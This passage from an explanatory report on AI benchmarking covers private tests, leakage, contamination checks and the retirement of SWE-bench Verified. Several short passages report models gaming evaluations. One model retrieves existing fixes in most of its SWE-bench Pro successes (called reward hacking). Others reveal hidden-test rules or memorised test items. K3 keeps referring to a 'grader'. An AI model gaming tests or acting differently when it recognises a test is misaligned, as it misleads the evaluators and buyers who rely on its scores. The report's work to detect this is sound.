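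How much society gains depends on how accurate the developer's guess is. Let B be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B times the share of probability one would have to move to make the developer's guess match the tasks' real importance. If mathematics and writing are equally important and the developer expects them 60% and 40% of the time, that share is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. But a developer who is sure that every evaluator will test mathematics and programming will train for those even if the test is secret. The researchers acknowledge that one can't always measure such beliefs.

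### How many tasks to reveal

One random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use several. If it draws k tasks and a model's scores across tasks have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the average is about s²/k. However, the developer sees more of the test with every round and learns which tasks to expect. When the developer starts with accurate beliefs and the evaluator never changes its selection of tasks, Truong and colleagues' bound on the loss is

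4Bm / (m + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number revealed so far, counting repeats. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, ten rounds, and a standard deviation of 30 points:

| | 10 tasks a round | 50 tasks a round |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one round's score | s²/10 | s²/50 |
| Standard error of one round's score | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Tasks revealed after ten rounds | 100 | 500 |
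| Bound on the loss | 400B / 1,100 = 0.36B | 2,000B / 1,500 = 1.33B |

Using 50 tasks a round instead of 10 cuts the standard error by more than half, but the second bound stops being informative in the seventh round rather than the 34th. The loss can never exceed B, the largest possible difference on any task, so the bound is useful only while it is below B, and it passes B once m exceeds 333. The lack of a useful bound doesn't prove that 50 tasks a round would do harm.

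An evaluator can slow the damage by finding gaps in its coverage, using sources such as users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark. The loss grew round after round without corrections, but with them it rose at first and then fell, and faster corrections kept it lower. Drawing new questions from the same mixture of tasks wouldn't achieve this, because developers would still learn which kinds of task to expect.

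The researchers also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round. For 1,000 possible tasks, the same standard deviation and an evaluator that replaces a tenth of its mixture each round, it gives about three. The standard error would then be 17 points, far too large for a leaderboard. The formula adds the variance and the bound on the loss with equal weight, so an evaluator that has to tell similar models apart should choose more tasks and accept faster leakage. Corrections may also be slow in practice. HELM, the collection of benchmarks mentioned earlier, added only about 20 in five years.

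### What secrecy costs

Private tests also require people to trust the evaluator. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues from the same research group, sets out the arguments for and against private benchmarks.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI models than for students. A student who takes the SAT, an American college entrance exam, remembers only a few questions, but a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the full text of every question and can store it for later training. A secret test can therefore leak when an evaluator uses it, even if nobody publishes a question.

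But outsiders can't tell whether a secret test measures what its name suggests. A test of "general intelligence" might consist mostly of programming. The evaluator may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also prepares training data for AI developers, so its customers' data may resemble its tests more than their competitors' data does. Mistakes, such as the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks, are also harder to find when the questions aren't public.

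Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. For the SAT, the College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, NIST withholds the images used in its long-running face recognition tests but publishes its methods and analyses of errors, including differences between demographic groups.

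This is a sensible division, but the researchers go too far in saying that an evaluator should also hide the rules for marking answers and combining scores. Whether a model should answer "I don't know" depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and a buyer can't use an average without knowing its weights. Publishing a test's design doesn't reveal wrong answers in a private key. To help find those, an evaluator can let independent auditors read the questions, or publish questions once it has retired them, although publishing them also shows developers what kinds of question to expect.

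### Private tests can make scores less informative

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market to see how secrecy might change the relation between scores and users' satisfaction. Six AI companies decided each month how to spend their budgets, while 51 groups of customers chose among their models. In the main runs, a language model made the companies' decisions. Each company had a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each of 13 benchmarks weighted these areas differently.

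The researchers compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which every benchmark was private. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between a benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the customers it was most relevant to for ten benchmarks. It widened the gap for the instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning benchmarks, and did so in all ten runs.

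The reason was that the private questions gave slightly different weights to the six abilities than the public ones had. The change in a benchmark's score is

change = Σ (private weight − public weight) × ability

Suppose a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning, and a clinical benchmark moves 15 percentage points of weight from knowledge to reasoning. The model's overall score rises by 0.15 × (70 − 50) = 3 points, although it is no more useful to doctors. In the simulation, companies had invested heavily in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so their models gained points on the private clinical test for the wrong ability.

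When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, the pattern disappeared. The result is therefore evidence about private tests that measure something different from their public description, not about secrecy itself. The ten-to-three split shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because Dave and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and with a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in simulations where companies followed simple rules. But the result does give evaluators a reason to have experts check, before private questions replace public ones, that both sets test the same abilities in the same proportions.

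### NIST's blind tests

A neutral organisation can reduce the conflicts of interest. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published a plan for such a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, so that developers can't train on the test, and publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty. A hospital, for example, could find out how several models handle its records without giving the records to the developers.

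PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* dates the announcement to 27 July and says participation is voluntary, so a company can withhold its best-known model or submit nothing. The first three tasks all involve images or video, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page scheduled testing to start in August. At launch, NIST had results from only one model. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but it will accept few new tests and models in the first phase.

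NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data. It also promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. That may reassure some companies, but they still have to hand over a model or give NIST a way to run it.

Secure computing might reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. In principle, such an environment could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the questions. It would not show whether the questions were good, and a company could still test many versions and publish only the best,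 as companies have done on Arena.

An evaluator can combine several of these protocols, since they address different problems:

| Protocol | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hidden answers for the final ranking | Final scores inflated by repeated submissions | Fewer examples in each set; the public leaderboard can still mislead |
| Reusable holdout | Accidental overfitting during a long analysis | Less precise figures; answers stop when the budget runs out |
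| Ladder | Learning hidden answers from small changes in score | No feedback on small improvements; weaker against people with many accounts |
| Tune-before-test | Most of the advantage from training on the test task | Computing time, training data and access to weights; describes the model after tuning |
| Tuning with one labelled example | The same, without a training set | Access to weights; can reinforce a model's common errors |
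| Private, randomly chosen tasks | Training only for a published list | Noisier scores; gradual leakage; errors that outsiders can't find |
| Regular changes to the mixture of tasks | Specialising in the tasks that past rounds revealed | A steady supply of new tasks; scores that are harder to compare over time |
| Blind testing by a neutral organisation | Training on the questions; many conflicts of interest | Limited capacity; dependence on companies that volunteer |

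## Checking whether a higher score means a better model

None of the protocols in the previous section completely prevents developers from fitting a test, so when a new model scores higher than an old one, an evaluator still has to check whether it does better work. Four comparisons can help, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Comparison | Cost | Gap that suggests fitting to the test | What else could cause the gap |
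|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions and freshly drawn ones | Very little if the questions have dates; otherwise weeks of writing and checking | The model does worse on new questions, by more than its rivals do | The new questions are harder; chance |
| Original questions and altered ones | Making the changes and checking the new answers | The model fails when details change | The changes made the questions harder or less clear |
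| The benchmark and related benchmarks | Running more tests, unless the scores are public | A high score on one benchmark only | The benchmarks differ in difficulty or in the skills they need |
| Scores and results in use | Experts' time, or a trial with users | A higher score without better results | The metric leaves out part of the job |

### Freshly drawn questions

Researchers had competed on ImageNet for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second version of its test. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. On the 10,000 new images, models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old ones. The researchers split this gap into three parts:

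old score − new score = fitting + difficulty + chance

Fitting is the part of the score gap caused by developers tuning their models on the old test. Difficulty is the part caused by any systematic difference between the old and new images. Chance is the part caused by which images the researchers happened to draw, and with 10,000 images it explains about one point at most.

To separate fitting from difficulty, they compared more than 60 models. Developers of later models had had more opportunities to tune on the old test, so fitting should have made those models lose the most. In fact, they lost slightly less. The scores lay close to a straight line:

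new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test therefore came with 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models barely changed. The researchers could reproduce the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images they had collected. The new test was evidently a little harder, and years of competition on the old test had done little to make it less useful for comparing models.

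A later study found clearer signs of fitting. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, called GSM1k. Greater difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. People asked to pick the new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than guessing, and people working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

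Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability also tended to lose more points, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But an overfitted model can still be capable. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

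For current models, the newest comparison is in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles with the dates on which people posted them. All nine models did worse on puzzles posted since about April 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier:

| Model | 2020 or earlier | Since about April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% |
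| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% |

Models may have seen the older puzzles in training, or the recent ones may be harder. A straight line through the nine pairs of scores has a slope of about 1.1, as on ImageNet, so harder puzzles could explain much of the pattern. Grok 4.7 is the main exception, about 12 points below the line. Nine models are too few to fit a line precisely, but harder questions tend to lower every model's score, so an evaluator who suspects a model was fitted to the older puzzles should look for outliers like this.

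Chance can also produce gaps when the new set is small. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared models on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 190 questions from 2025 than on those from 2019 to 2024. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on 190 questions alone is ±5.7 points.

### Altered questions

An evaluator who can't write new questions can use software to generate variants of old ones. *VeRA* (2026) did this with the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems have circulated widely. Average accuracy across 16 models was 14.2 points lower on the variants than on the original problems.

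The variants might simply have been harder. To check, the researchers used the same process on a control set, which had problems of similar difficulty that fewer people had shared. They then calculated

excess drop = drop on the well-known problems − drop on the control problems

The excess was 13.2 points (95% interval 9.9 to 16.4), so the control problems lost only about one point. This is strong evidence that familiarity had inflated the AIME scores, whether or not any developer intended it.

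Coding agents show a similar drop, though this comparison had no control. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination, according to the research group Epoch AI. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two recent models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi still scored higher, and some of the changes may have made the tasks harder. But a company should probably give more weight to the lower scores, because its own tasks will never match the benchmark exactly.

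### Test questions in a model's output

A model's output can be direct evidence of contamination. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same benchmark, with the right answers, though none of these were in the prompt.

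Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake, and 80% of the GSM8K test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and less than 1%. The researchers then marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | With reproduced questions marked wrong |
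|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved many of the reproduced questions even if it had never seen them. On GSM8K, for example, it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce, compared with 91% of the whole test. It may also have seen some of the questions it did not reproduce, so nobody can tell ERNIE's true rank from these scores.

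Finished models can show similar signs. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a harmony exercise, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the exercise doesn't mention. An automatic judge made the counts, and a model could guess some conventional rules, but the difference between the two versions is harder to explain that way.

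### Rankings and absolute scores

Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks establish rankings more than absolute scores. For example, a network that was 76% accurate on ImageNet didn't keep that accuracy on a new set of photographs, but it usually still outperformed the networks it had beaten before. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

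The argument is weaker for language models. ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same images, so a higher score usually came from a better design. AI companies choose their own training data, so a higher score can also come from data that resemble the test or contain it. Tune-before-test is meant to correct for data that resemble the test. On GSM1k, some models lost 8 points and others none, so a model with a seven-point lead could fall behind.

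Rankings of the leading models still seem fairly robust. In Puzzling-Bench, the top three kept their order on the recent puzzles, and Grok 4.7 fell the most, from sixth to eighth. ERNIE's case shows that an evaluator shouldn't assume every model's ranking is robust.

### Related benchmarks

A model that has become better at programming should do better on several programming benchmarks. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, but 0% on DeepSWE. The gap could come from fitting to SWE-bench Pro, or from DeepSWE's tasks being harder, since a weaker model can fail all of them without having had any unfair advantage on SWE-bench Pro.

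The software company Cognition found a similar spread when it replaced its benchmark with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 9 to 11 points lower than on version 1.1, while the other four scored 19 to 26 points lower. The reference solutions in the new version change 67% more files on average, so the larger losses may reflect differences in ability that the easier version couldn't measure. A change in order is more informative than a fall in scores, and SWE-2 went from third to last of the six while the others kept their order.

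Comparisons between different fields are weaker evidence. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3's coding scores matched those of stronger models, but that it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on biology benchmarks. The difference may just mean that K3 is better at code. K3 also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

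### Results in use

Experts can judge a model's work by the standards they apply in their own jobs. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68.

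Even after this adjustment, approval rates were 24 points below the benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the bug, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written.

This gap isn't good evidence of fitting, because the benchmark never measured code quality. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the gap could lead a buyer who looked only at test results to pick the wrong model, because GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

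A company can compare two models on its own work with less labelling by checking only the cases on which they disagree. For example, the energy supplier could run its old and new models on the same 1,000 messages. Suppose they disagree on 60. Every message is either urgent or routine, so exactly one model is right about each of these. Staff label the 60 messages without seeing which model gave which answer. If the new model is right on 40 and the old one on 20, the new model's accuracy is 2 points higher, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points.

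### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Even a carefully checked benchmark can stop being useful within two years. The original SWE-bench took bugs and their fixes from 12 open-source projects. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a cleaner version. Three programmers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped the 68% in which at least one of them found a serious flaw. It then selected 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the tasks.

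By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

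These tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, which leaves at most 418 sound ones out of 500, or 84%. The best score was 81%, so models would soon have had to meet unstated requirements to improve further.

A model can do this if it remembers the real fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one, it brought up a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the fix or specific wording from some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

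OpenAI withdrew this recommendation after five months, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

Some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Agents can also look up the answer. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models, but it did not name a successor. DeepSWE is one such benchmark.

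### Audit trails

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks were removed, what unstated details the tests require, how leakage was limited and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than others, the publisher would add a second score for the cleaner ones. Companies would follow the same rule for their internal benchmarks.

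The second score can change which model looks better. Suppose model A solves 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 flawed ones, and model B solves 395, including 5 flawed ones. A leads 80% to 79% on the full benchmark, but B leads 93% to 91% on the other 418 tasks. Outsiders can't do this calculation for real models, because OpenAI published its reviewers' labels in 2024 but not the task-by-task results of its two later audits.

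### Which benchmarks companies choose to report

Companies can also make a model look better by choosing which results to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 companies and research organisations highlighted in announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were widely used.

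If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, and each company can publish a table of only the benchmarks on which its own model leads. The study doesn't show how often companies do this. It covers announcements but not the longer technical documents, which may contain less flattering results, and some benchmarks are rare because they test an unusual skill. But readers can check whether a company has dropped a benchmark it reported for its previous model.

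A table can also mix results from different versions of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks". An audit trail should therefore record the exact version that produced each score.

### Monitoring after release

Once people are using a model, an evaluator can check whether the assumptions behind the test still hold. The energy supplier's deployment statement lists its main assumptions, and staff can attach a warning sign to each:

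| Assumption | What staff track | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% of messages come from the app | Share by channel, every day | More than 50% for a week | Reweight the test and label more app messages |
| About 10% of messages are urgent | Share of urgent messages in a labelled sample | A share well outside the range expected by chance | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| The rules on urgency are the same | Rule changes, and disagreements between staff and model | A new rule, or repeated errors on one kind of message | Relabel examples and retrain |
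| Customers don't write to please the model | Routine messages that contain "emergency" | A rising number of false alarms among them | Give the word less weight |
| The model itself hasn't changed | Version number, and answers to 200 fixed messages each week | More changed answers than usual | Run the full test again |

Staff can detect some problems within days by counting channels and words automatically. Errors take longer to find because somebody has to label messages. The supplier planned to label 300 random messages a month and act if accuracy fell by more than 5 points. If the model's normal accuracy is 90%, this check will raise a false alarm in fewer than one month in 200. It will detect a real fall to 80% in about 98% of months, but a fall to 85% in only about half.

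The alarm is much worse at detecting missed emergencies. A sample of 300 contains about 30 urgent messages. If the model starts to miss 40% of them instead of 10%, it makes only nine more errors. That lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the alarm would not go off in nearly nine months out of ten. Staff should therefore count missed urgent messages separately. An alarm set at eight or more misses out of 30 would detect this failure in about 95% of months and go off by chance in fewer than 1%.

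The sample has to include messages that the model marked as routine, since otherwise staff would never see the emergencies it missed. Staff should also label each message before seeing the model's answer, so that it doesn't influence them.

The supplier should retest the whole system after any warning sign and before any change it can foresee, such as a new version of the model, new instructions or the takeover of a competitor. It should also retest at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, because some changes will produce no warning sign. Each retest needs newly labelled messages, because staff will have used the old ones to diagnose and fix the model.
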